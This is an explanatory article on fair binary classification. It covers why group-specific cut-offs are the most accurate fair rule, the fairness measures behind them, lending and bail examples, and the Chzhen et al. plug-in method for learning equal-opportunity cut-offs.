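# Fair classifiers that need the sensitive attribute at decision time, and why they are often not allowed to have it

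## Classifiers, sensitive attributes and measures of fairness

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with automated yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a job interview or bail. It tries to keep those decisions from falling unequally on groups such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. Some of its methods apply a different standard to each group, so they need each person's sex, race or age at the moment of decision. These are in theory the most accurate fair methods, but law, privacy rules and missing data often prevent decision-makers from using them.

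### A lending example

A bank deciding whom to lend to knows certain features $X$ of each applicant, such as income, debts, past payments and the age of the oldest account, but not whether the applicant will repay. The true label $Y$ is 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults. A binary classifier is a rule that turns the features into a decision $\hat Y$, here 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".

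Most classifiers do this in two steps. They first compute a score, the estimated probability that the person will repay given the features, $\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$. They then compare the score with a cut-off and approve everyone at or above it. If a bad loan and a missed good customer cost the bank the same, the best cut-off is 1/2. Lending is rarely like that. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, supposes that a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. A loan then pays only if $\eta > 6(1-\eta)$, which puts the cut-off at 6/7, or about 0.86. (Many papers predict default instead of repayment, so that "positive" means the bad outcome. Here it always means the good one.)

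During training, the bank builds its score from the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes it already knows. At decision time, also called test time or prediction time, it applies the finished rule to the features of a new applicant, whose outcome it does not yet know. The distinction matters because the bank may have a piece of information at one stage but not the other.

### Four kinds of access to the sensitive attribute

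A sensitive attribute, $S$, is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that divides people into groups and that law or ethics protects. In the least restrictive setting, the bank has this attribute both in training and at decision time. The classifier is then a function of two inputs, $g(x,s)$, so two people with the same features $x$ but different values of $s$ can get different decisions. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) defines every classifier this way. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) calls such a classifier group-aware.

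Under a stricter arrangement, the bank has the attribute for its past borrowers but may not use it for new applicants. The trained rule $g(x)$ takes only the features as input, and Hou and Zhang call it group-blind. The rule is blind only at decision time, because race or sex may still have influenced every parameter during training.

Sometimes the sensitive attribute is available only for audits. As Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the usual measures of fairness depend only on the decision, the group and the outcome, so an auditor does not need to inspect the model. The US Federal Reserve published data of this kind in a 2007 report on credit scoring. According to *Classification*, the data cover 174,047 people with both a score and an outcome, and the information on race came from the Social Security Administration, to which people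 had reported it themselves. Such data are enough to measure how a score works for each group without using anyone's race in a lending decision.

Finally, the bank may have no group data at all. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US creditors, who must ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, religion or sex. An outsider who wants to check such a system has to infer the groups first. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) calls this situation "fairness under unawareness", though Wang and colleagues use the phrase only when someone leaves the attribute out on purpose. In many real cases, some group data is available but not all of it. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that 14% of teenage users share a complete profile with Meta.

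### Three measures of fairness

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for a loan, and 60 of the older and 40 of the younger would repay. The younger applicants have shorter payment records and tend to score lower. The table shows which applicants the bank approves under the same cut-off score for both groups, and under rules that each meet one of three measures of fairness. The numbers are invented.

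| Rule | Older applicants approved | Younger applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 70 (54 would repay, 16 would default) | 30 (24 would repay, 6 would default) |
| Demographic parity | 50 (43 and 7) | 50 (30 and 20) |
| Equal opportunity | 53 (45 and 8) | 48 (30 and 18) |
| Equalized odds | 57 (45 and 12) | 48 (30 and 18) |

Demographic parity means that the share of people approved is the same in every group:

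$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=b).$$

A single cut-off for both groups falls far short of demographic parity, with 70 approvals in one group and 30 in the other. Approving 50 from each would satisfy it. But Hardt and colleagues, repeating an earlier argument by Dwork and coauthors, find two faults in the measure. First, it allows the bank to choose its 50 older borrowers by score and its 50 younger ones at random. About 30 of those younger borrowers would then default, leaving their group with a worse record than before. Second, it rules out perfect foresight, because a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60 older borrowers and 40 younger ones. One advantage of demographic parity is that it doesn't use the true label. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where the label comes from a flawed or biased measurement.

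Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, looks only at people who would repay. Among them, the share approved must be the same in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a, Y=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=b, Y=1).$$

With a single cut-off, 54 of the 60 reliable older applicants (90%) get a loan, but only 24 of the 40 reliable younger ones (60%) do. In the third row of the table, both shares are 75% (45 of 60 and 30 of 40).

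Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=b, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

The equal-opportunity row fails this test, since the bank approves 8 of 40 older defaulters (20%) and 18 of 60 younger ones (30%). The last row passes because the bank lends to four more older people who will default, which makes no younger applicant better off. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns about this effect in its own equalized-odds tool and calls it "leveling down", a term from philosophy.

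The last row also breaks demographic parity, with 57 approvals against 48. Under equalized odds, every group has the same approval rate $t$ among repayers and the same rate $f$ among defaulters. If a share $p$ of a group would repay, the group's overall approval rate is $tp + f(1-p)$, or $f + (t-f)p$, which here is $0.30 + 0.45p$. Two groups with different $p$ can have the same overall approval rate only if $t = f$, in which case the decisions carry no information about repayment. *Classification* proves the general version. One therefore has to choose between the measures, and the choice depends mostly on how far one trusts the label.

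### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing age, sex or race from the data does not make a classifier fair, for reasons that are easy to confuse with one another.

First, the groups differ in their other features. The common cut-off in the table did not use age and still approved 70 against 30. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, built an artificial hiring dataset to show this. In it, past hiring depends only on work experience, and an applicant with about ten years has an even chance of being hired. Men average 11 years of experience and women average 5. A classifier that reproduces these past decisions hires men at a much higher rate, even though it does not use sex.

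Other features can act as proxies, revealing the attribute in part or in full. The age of someone's oldest bank account is a strong clue to the person's age, and Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, note that a zip code often correlates with race. Weak proxies can also identify the group accurately when combined. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. One such feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred together 84%, and four hundred 98%. If the features determine the group completely, so that $s = h(x)$ for some function $h$, then any group-aware rule $g(x,s)$ makes the same decisions as the group-blind rule $g(x,h(x))$, and removing $s$ from the inputs does not limit which decisions a classifier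 can make.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) covers group-blind and group-aware rules with a single formula. A group-blind rule must use the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that a person belongs to a group given their features. Supplying the sensitive attribute makes that probability exactly 0 or 1, so the group-aware case is a special case of the group-blind one.

If the bank deleted the proxies too, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls "suppression", it would lose good evidence about repayment, such as the age of the oldest account. When there are many features, there may also be no short list of proxies to delete. *Classification* gives the example of a company that predicts income from DNA. DNA carries information about ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, and removing a few genetic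 markers would not remove that information.

Deleting the sensitive attribute can also cause harm, since the same feature may mean different things in different groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork and coauthors, describes an organisation that looks for talent by selecting people who chose economics, unaware that this picks out the wrong people in one minority's culture. The organisation can accept equal shares of both groups and still choose badly within the minority, because it ignores group membership.

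### Which methods need the attribute at decision time

If deletion fails, the bank has to intervene in another way, and researchers classify these interventions by stage. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 123 change the training data, 212 change the training process and 56 change the output of a finished model (some do more than one).

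A simple way to change the data is to edit the labels. In a technique called "massaging", the bank flips some of the labels on past cases close to the border between yes and no, then trains in the ordinary way on the edited records. It needs the sensitive attribute to choose which labels to flip, but not afterwards. The exception among methods that change the data is one that converts people's features differently depending on their group, because the bank must then know each new applicant's group to convert their features too.

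Constraining the training means searching for the most accurate rule among those that meet the fairness measure. Agarwal and colleagues do this by penalizing each violation. If the current rule approves too few younger people, the algorithm raises the penalty for refusing them and trains again. It repeats this until neither the rule nor the penalties can improve much. The result is a random mixture of the rules found along the way. The algorithm uses the attribute only to set the penalties, so the final classifier can be group-blind.

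Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the decisions based on its output, usually by giving each group its own cut-off. It therefore needs the sensitive attribute for each decision. An example in Fairlearn's documentation predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted and equalizes the true positive rate between the sexes. A man with a score of 0.105 always gets the prediction "yes", while a woman with the same score gets it with a probability of about 37%.

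A method's family does not always determine whether it needs the sensitive attribute at decision time. A designer can make the attribute an input to a constrained model, and Hou and Zhang have a form of post-processing for the group-blind case that uses estimates of group membership instead. The requirement depends on whether $S$ is an input to the finished rule.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They trained 11,000 models on data from two large US surveys and measured violations of equalized odds. In each comparison, they took the most accurate model, chosen without regard to fairness, and gave each racial group its own cut-off. At every level of fairness, the result matched or beat every other model. Agarwal and colleagues had objected that post-processing is not guaranteed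 to find the most accurate fair classifier, and it fails to do so in some constructed cases. Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data, probably because good models of tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text.

The simplest method, using group-specific cut-offs, has the best record, and researchers are still extending it. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use such cut-offs to satisfy several fairness measures approximately at once. Much of the theory assumes that the sensitive attribute is available at decision time. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) report in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that four of eight earlier theories of the best fair classifier, including that of Chzhen and colleagues,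 do not cover the case where the attribute is missing at that point.

The method that performs best in theory needs the sensitive attribute for each decision, but the people who would run it often cannot get that attribute or are not allowed to use it. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) notes that using the attribute at decision time is infeasible or illegal in certain applications. It gives the example of a regulator that alone holds the data on race. A lender might be able to run one joint encrypted computation with the regulator to train a model, but probably not a new one for every applicant.

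## Why the most accurate fair rule uses a cut-off for each group

Many rules satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. The most accurate of them compares each person's score with a cut-off that depends on the person's group.

### Two groups, one cut-off

Suppose a lender has equally many applicants from two groups, A and B, and scores each applicant by their exact probability of repaying. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Approving someone who won't repay and rejecting someone who would each count as one error, so the lender makes the fewest errors by approving everyone who scores 0.5 or more.

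This rule approves 75% of the people in A who would repay, but 60.9% of those in B. Repayers cluster at the high scores, so the share of them below a cut-off $t$ is $t^2$ in group A and $(t/0.8)^2$ in group B. Equal opportunity requires approving the same share of repayers in both groups, which happens whenever B's cut-off is 0.8 times A's. Many pairs of cut-offs meet this condition, but some produce more errors than others.

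| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 60.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 75% | 75% | 27.5% |
| 0.625 | 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 27.7% |
| 5/9 | 4/9 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 27.2% |

The lender could bring B up to A's rate (second row) or A down to B's (third row). Moving both cut-offs, as in the last row, adds the fewest errors, about 3.5 per thousand applicants. The lender then refuses an applicant from A who scores 0.5 but approves one from B with the same score.

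The last row also satisfies demographic parity, since the lender approves 44.4% of each group. This happens because B's scores in this example are a shrunken copy of A's. The two measures usually lead to different cut-offs.

### From the fairness gap to the cut-off

Let $g(x,s)$ be the probability that the lender approves a person with features $x$ in group $s$, and let $\eta(x,s)$ be that person's score, now computed with the group taken into account. Refusing the person produces an error with probability $\eta$, and approving produces one with probability $1-\eta$. Switching from refusal to approval therefore changes the expected number of errors by $1-2\eta$, and the error rate of the whole rule is

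$$P(\hat Y \neq Y) = P(Y=1) + E\big[g(X,S)\,(1-2\eta(X,S))\big].$$

For demographic parity, the fairness gap is the approval rate in group A minus the approval rate in group B. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the groups' shares of all applicants, approving someone from A pushes the gap up in proportion to $1/p_a$, and approving someone from B pushes it down in proportion to $1/p_b$. Now add the gap, times a multiplier $\lambda$, to the error rate:

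$$\text{errors} + \lambda \cdot \text{gap} = P(Y=1) + E\big[g(X,S)\,(1-2\eta(X,S)+\lambda w(S))\big],$$

where $w(a)=1/p_a$ and $w(b)=-1/p_b$. Nothing in one person's bracket depends on the decision about anyone else. The lender can therefore minimise the total one person at a time, by approving everyone whose bracket is negative and refusing everyone whose bracket is positive. This means approving when

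$$\eta(x,a) > \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2p_a} \quad \text{in group A}, \qquad \eta(x,b) > \frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2p_b} \quad \text{in group B}.$$

The features have dropped out except through the score. What remains is a cut-off for each group.

This rule minimises errors plus a penalty, whereas the lender wanted the fewest errors among rules with no gap. The two coincide when $\lambda$ makes the gap zero. Any other rule with no gap also has no penalty, so if it made fewer errors it would have a smaller total, which is impossible because the cut-off rule has the smallest total. A suitable $\lambda$ exists because the gap shrinks as $\lambda$ rises, and at a large enough $\lambda$ the rule refuses everyone in A. The only exception is a tie, when so many people share one score that the gap jumps past zero, and the lender then has to approve some of the tied people at random. Chzhen and colleagues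 assume that there are no ties and that each group contains some people who score at least 1/2.

For equal opportunity, only approvals of people who would repay affect the gap. An approval in group A then moves the gap in proportion to the person's score, $\eta/q_a$, where $q_a = P(Y=1,S=a)$ is the share of all applicants who belong to A and would repay. The same steps give

$$\eta(x,a) > \frac{1}{2-\lambda/q_a}, \qquad \eta(x,b) > \frac{1}{2+\lambda/q_b}.$$

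In the example, $q_a$ is 0.25 and $q_b$ is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the formulas give 1/1.8 and 1/2.25, the 5/9 and 4/9 in the table. Under demographic parity, the correction is a fixed amount added to 1/2, and $\lambda = 1/18$ gives the same two cut-offs. If the two kinds of error are weighted differently, the ordinary cut-off for those weights replaces 1/2 as the starting point.

The multiplier is the number of extra errors the lender accepts per unit of gap closed. Refusing an applicant from A at the 5/9 cut-off adds an expected 1/9 of an error, and so does approving an applicant from B at 4/9. If one of these steps added fewer errors than the other, the lender could do more of it and less of the other, and reach the same fairness with fewer errors.

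Lipton and colleagues start from the most accurate rule and change decisions one at a time. The lender turns approvals in the favoured group into refusals, lowest scores first, and refusals in the other group into approvals, highest scores first. Within each group, a person with a higher score therefore never loses out to a person with a lower one. Error also grows faster as the gap closes, because the first people whose decisions change are about as likely to repay as not. In the example, closing the first half of the 14-point gap adds about 0.09 percentage points of error and closing the second half adds about 0.26. Zeng and colleagues prove that the curve relating error to the remaining gap is convex for a large family of fairness measures, so a lender who accepts a small gap avoids a disproportionate share of the added error.

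### Hardt, Price and Srebro: credit scores and lotteries

Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the best rule under equal opportunity or equalized odds needs only a person's score and group. If a fair rule uses other features too, we can replace each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same score and group before applying the rule. Since people with the same score are equally likely to repay, this changes neither the error rate nor the fairness measure. The replaced features add no information about the applicant, so a rule based only on score and group does just as well. For equal opportunity, two fixed cut-offs, one for each group, are enough.

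They tested the rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, from the Federal Reserve report on credit scoring, with race as the sensitive attribute. The hypothetical lender makes money on anyone whose chance of avoiding default exceeds 82%. Without a fairness constraint, the lender would earn the most by using a separate cut-off for each race, because people with the same credit score repay at different rates in different groups. A single cut-off for everyone keeps 99.3% of that maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

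The ordering of the rules is more informative than the figures, because the figures depend on a broad definition of default. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account. They chose this definition because it brings out the differences between the rules. At the usual cut-off of 620 points, 18% of people default in this sense, but only about 2% default on a given new loan.

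Equalized odds reduces accuracy more because two cut-offs are usually not enough to achieve it. In the two-group example, the fair pair of cut-offs equalizes the repayers' approval rates but approves 19.8% of A's defaulters and 28.0% of B's. Every other pair that equalizes the repayers' rates also leaves the defaulters' rates unequal (apart from approving everyone or no one), because at every such rate the score separates repayers from defaulters better in A than in B. The lender cannot make B's scores more informative, so it has to make its decisions in A less accurate. The rule with the fewest errors sets B's cut-off at about 0.45 and, in A, refuses everyone below 0.31, approves everyone above 0.73 and tosses a fair coin for the 42% of the group in between. The lender then approves 68.5% of repayers and 27.5% of defaulters in each group, and its error rate rises to 29.3%.

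Such a lottery gives a person near the top of the band the same chance as a person near the bottom. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) replaces this fixed chance with one that rises with the score. On the credit data of Hardt and colleagues, a white applicant with a rescaled score of 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times more likely to get a loan than one with a score of 25, depending on the curve used to set the chances. The rule still satisfies equalized odds with comparable accuracy, but many decisions still depend on chance.

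### Corbett-Davies and coauthors: bail

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that group-specific cut-offs are optimal under a fairness constraint when deciding whom to jail before trial. Their utility measure counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracts a fixed amount for each person detained. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single level of risk. If the rule must detain the same share of each racial group, the best one detains the riskiest people in each group up to that share, so each group has its own cut-off.

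They proved the same for a measure they call predictive equality, under which people who would not commit a violent crime face the same detention rate in every group. This is equal opportunity if release is the positive decision and not committing a violent crime is the positive label. The proof shows how to improve any rule that does not use a single cut-off for each group. Such a rule detains some low-risk people while releasing some higher-risk people from the same group. A larger share of the low-risk people would not commit a violent crime, so the court can release a few of them and detain a larger number of the higher-risk people without changing how many such people it detains. The net increase in detainees consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime.

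To estimate the loss from imposing fairness constraints, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding it did not improve the predictions. They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
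|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend violently | 14% | 7% |

The single cut-off also does harm, but to different people. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

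### Menon and Williamson: partial fairness

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017; conference version 2018) works out the penalised form of the problem used in the derivation above. This form suits decision-makers who want to shrink a gap without closing it, because they can adjust $\lambda$. In the general formula, a person's cut-off rises with their probability of belonging to the favoured group. When the sensitive attribute is an input, the formula reduces to one constant cut-off per group.

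The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how strongly the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. If the people who clear the ordinary cut-off are already a fair mix of both groups, the constraint changes no decisions and no accuracy is lost. The more closely the two predictions match, the more decisions the constraint reverses, and the further those people are from the cut-off.

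Later papers have generalized the result. Zeng and colleagues derive cut-offs for several fairness measures at once from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the corrected cut-offs to several sensitive attributes. A lender still has to estimate the true scores and the right $\lambda$ from data. Chzhen and colleagues gave an explicit equation for the equal-opportunity multiplier to help with this estimation.

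### Inaccurate scores

The derivation treats the score as the true probability of repayment in each group, but real scores are estimates. Hardt and colleagues bound how much accuracy this can lose. If, for every cut-off and for each combination of group and outcome, the share of people above the cut-off differs by at most one percentage point between the estimated score and the true one, then some fair rule based on the estimated score has an error rate within about 2.8 points of the best possible. Small errors in the score thus lead to small losses, but the score has to be accurate within each group, which good average accuracy over everyone does not ensure.

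A common check is calibration, which requires that among people with the same score, the same share turn out positive in every group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a score can pass this check and still be rigged. Suppose that a fifth of Black defendants and a fifth of white defendants would reoffend, and that a court jails everyone whose risk exceeds 30%. An official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average of 20%. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, yet no white defendant goes to jail. The optimality proof takes the information in the score as given, so it does not rule out scores made by collecting or using less information about one group than about another.

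### Unreliable labels

Wrong labels are harder to detect because they distort both the score and the fairness measure. Suppose the true repayment probabilities in group B also run evenly from 0 to 1, but the records wrongly list one in five of B's repayers as defaulters. The lender would then see scores from 0 to 0.8, so its records would look exactly as they do in the example. A recorded score of 0.4 in group B would mean a true probability of 0.5, so the most accurate rule would use cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.4, as in the second row of the first table. This rule would approve 75% of the true repayers in both groups, and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness would disappear.

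In criminal justice, the label is usually an arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may make Black people more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crime, which would make white defendants look safer than they are. They consider the problem smaller for violent crime, because the racial make-up of those arrested for it matches victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. Demographic parity ignores the label but only partly fixes the problem, because the flawed score still determines who is approved within each group.

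### Restricted models

The proof considers all possible rules, but a real learning algorithm searches only a limited set. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this makes a large difference. The sensitive attribute matches the label 95% of the time, and the only other feature matches the label 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier copies the attribute, so its decisions contain no information beyond group membership. Anyone who later corrects those decisions for equalized odds must give everyone the same chance of a yes, which is wrong half the time. A rule that followed the other feature would have satisfied equalized odds with only 10% errors.

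Much of this failure comes from discarding the scores. In the same case, people in the favoured group score 0.99 or 0.68 depending on the feature, and people in the other group score 0.32 or 0.01. A cut-off of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other recovers the good rule exactly. Keeping the scores does not help if the model is so simple that its scores ignore the feature, as can happen when a linear model may use only one input. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training. They propose training under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then correcting the result on the other half. The penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues also works with restricted models.

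Cruz and Hardt saw no such failure in their survey data, so the assumption seems safe for flexible models that output probabilities from tabular data, but it is unsafe for a system that outputs only "yes" or "no".

### Is parity the right aim?

Someone can accept the proof and still reject the constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that approval rates and error rates are poor evidence of unequal treatment, because they average over people who are nowhere near the cut-off. Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the two-group example, only group A has applicants who score above 0.8. Among A's applicants who score below 0.8, the single cut-off approves 60.9% of those who would repay, the same share as in group B. The whole gap between A's 75% and B's 60.9% therefore comes from people whom any sensible lender would approve. Corbett-Davies and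 colleagues also show that such gaps can arise between groups with the same average risk, if the risks in one group are more spread out.

On this view, equal treatment means applying the same cut-off to everyone, so a lender who uses 0.5 for all applicants already treats them alike. Separate cut-offs would introduce the unequal treatment they are supposed to remove, because the two applicants who both score 0.5 could get different decisions depending on their group.

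Hardt and colleagues answer that the decision-maker is partly responsible for the spread of scores. If 40% of a group would repay but the lender has no information that distinguishes its members, everyone in the group scores 0.4. A single cut-off of 0.5 then refuses them all, including those who would repay. The lender loses little by this and has little reason to look for better data, especially if the group is small. Equal opportunity shifts the burden of the uncertainty from those borrowers to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting more informative features. As predictions improve, scores move towards 0 and 1, the share of repayers approved moves towards 100% in every group, and the lender loses less by meeting the constraint. This defence does not extend to demographic parity, which even perfect predictions can violate.

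Deciding who is right in a given case requires knowing how the features came about, which can't be determined from the statistics alone. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the most accurate score relies on a feature that merely reveals the group, such as the language a person speaks at home, and correcting the score looks like removing profiling. In the other, the score measures something like wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines repayment, and the same correction looks like affirmative action.

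The argument from incentives is most convincing in lending and hiring, where the company that makes the errors also bears the losses and can buy better information. It is weaker for bail, where the victims of additional crimes bear much of the burden and courts have few ways to improve the predictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the harm there without separate cut-offs, such as detaining fewer people from every group or replacing jail with supervision in the community. They also concede that their utility measure covers only immediate effects. For instance, lending more to a minority that banks have long neglected might bring benefits over decades that a count of this year's defaults would not include.

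## Learning the cut-offs from data: the study by Chzhen and coauthors

A lender who wants to use the best equal-opportunity rule knows neither the true scores nor the multiplier that sets the cut-offs. In a paper first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, Chzhen and colleagues showed how to estimate both. Their "plug-in" method takes the formula for the ideal rule and replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. They proved that the resulting rule approaches the best fair rule as the amount of data grows.

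Statisticians have long used plug-in methods for ordinary classification. That task is easier because, without a fairness constraint, the lender knows the cut-off in advance and only has to estimate the scores. Under equal opportunity, the right cut-offs depend on how the scores are spread within each group, so the lender has to learn the cut-offs as well.

### A formula with one unknown

Chzhen and colleagues call the multiplier $\theta$, so the equal-opportunity cut-offs from the previous section become $1/(2-\theta/q_a)$ in group A and $1/(2+\theta/q_b)$ in group B, where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay. Hardt and colleagues had given no explicit expression for these cut-offs. With the formula, a single number remains to be found, and the following equation determines it:

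$$\frac{E[\eta(X,a)\,g(X,a)\mid S=a]}{E[\eta(X,a)\mid S=a]}=\frac{E[\eta(X,b)\,g(X,b)\mid S=b]}{E[\eta(X,b)\mid S=b]}.$$

Each side is the approval rate among one group's repayers. In the two-group example, where $q_a$ is 0.25 and $q_b$ is 0.2, different values of $\theta$ give these results:

| $\theta$ | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
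| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| 0.025 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 72.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 60.9% | 75.0% |

The two rates are equal at $\theta = 0.05$. A simple search can find this point because A's rate falls and B's rises as $\theta$ grows.

The search also only needs to cover values of $\theta$ between −2 and 2. If $\theta$ were so large that $2-\theta/q_a$ was zero or negative, the rule would refuse everyone in A, and equal opportunity would require it to refuse all of B's repayers too. But B's cut-off would be below 1/2, and Chzhen and coauthors assume that some people in each group score at least 1/2, so the rule would approve some of them. This contradiction means $\theta$ must be smaller than $2q_a$, which is at most 2, and the same argument with the groups swapped gives the lower limit. Hou and Zhang later halved the range by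 showing that a positive $\theta$ cannot exceed $q_a$, since A's cut-off would then pass 1. In the example, that leaves only values from −0.2 to 0.25.

### The algorithm

The equation for $\theta$ contains scores but no outcomes, so a lender can estimate the equal-opportunity gap on people whose outcomes are still unknown. If five recent applicants from one group have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the lender expects 2.5 of them to repay, the sum of the scores. A cut-off of 0.6 would approve the first two, whose scores sum to 1.6, so the estimated approval rate among repayers is 1.6/2.5, or 64%.

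The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Use labelled data (features, group and outcome) to estimate the score $\hat\eta(x,s)$. Any learning method that outputs probabilities will do.
2. Use unlabelled data (features and group, but no outcome) to estimate $q_a$ and $q_b$, by multiplying each group's share of the sample by its average estimated score.
3. For values of $\theta$ between −2 and 2, work out the two cut-offs and estimate the gap on the unlabelled data. Keep the $\theta$ with the smallest gap.
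4. At decision time, compute the new applicant's score and compare it with the cut-off for that applicant's group.

The smallest gap in step 3 may not be exactly zero, because applicants cross the cut-offs one at a time, so the estimated gap changes in small jumps. The search is fast even when the scores come from a very complicated model, because it involves only one number. Step 4 uses the sensitive attribute twice, once as an input to the score and once to choose the cut-off.

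Unlabelled data are often much easier to collect than labelled data. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid, but it has the applications immediately. Those applications must still record each applicant's group, so the method reduces the need for outcome data but not for sensitive data. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled samples come from the same population. Lenders usually violate this assumption, because they observe repayment only for the people they approved.

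### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem establishes consistency. As both samples grow without limit, the expected gap of the learned rule goes to zero, and its expected error rate ends up no higher than that of the best fair rule. (With less data the error rate can even be lower, since a rule that still has a small gap may make fewer errors than a perfectly fair one.)

Some of the assumptions are technical, and a lender can satisfy them by adjusting the estimated scores. The estimated scores must have no ties, which the lender can ensure by adding a tiny amount of noise that shrinks as the data grow. The average estimated score in each group must also not approach zero too quickly, because the gap formula divides by it. The lender can prevent this by setting a small minimum score. The other assumptions are about the true scores and come from the derivation of the formula: there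 are no ties, and some people in each group score 1/2 or above. The lender cannot make these true.

The demanding assumption is that the estimated scores converge to the true ones, on average, within each group. Chzhen and colleagues list methods that provably satisfy it under certain conditions. Nearest-neighbour averaging does so if the true score changes smoothly with the features, and regularized logistic regression does so if the true scores follow a logistic model. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, do so in various settings. If the lender fits a model of the wrong form, more data will not make the estimated scores converge to the true ones.

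The proof compares the learned rule with an imaginary one that uses the same estimated scores but also uses the exact mix of features and groups in the population. The imaginary rule does worse than the ideal one only because its scores are wrong, and the proof bounds this loss by their average error. The learned rule differs from the imaginary one only because it uses a sample of $N$ unlabelled people instead of the whole population. All the rules being compared are cut-offs on one score, so the sample averages are close to the true averages for every cut-off at once, and the difference between the learned and imaginary rules shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

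For fairness, the proof gives an explicit bound. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the average absolute errors of the scores in the two groups, then

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2e_a}{P(Y=1\mid S=a)}+\frac{2e_b}{P(Y=1\mid S=b)}+\frac{C}{m\sqrt N},$$

where $m$ is a lower limit on the average estimated score in either group and $C$ is a constant.

The bound shows that a result about unlimited data guarantees little for a particular lender. In the two-group example, half of A and 40% of B would repay. If the scores are off by an average of two percentage points in each group, the first two terms alone add up to 18 points, more than the 14-point gap that the single cut-off produced. The bound describes a bad case, in which the errors all push the same way, and the actual gap would usually be much smaller. But no amount of unlabelled data would reduce those 18 points, because the method measures the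 gap with the same scores that may be wrong. If the model overestimates how many of B's low scorers will repay, the estimated gap is wrong too, and the unlabelled data can't reveal the error.

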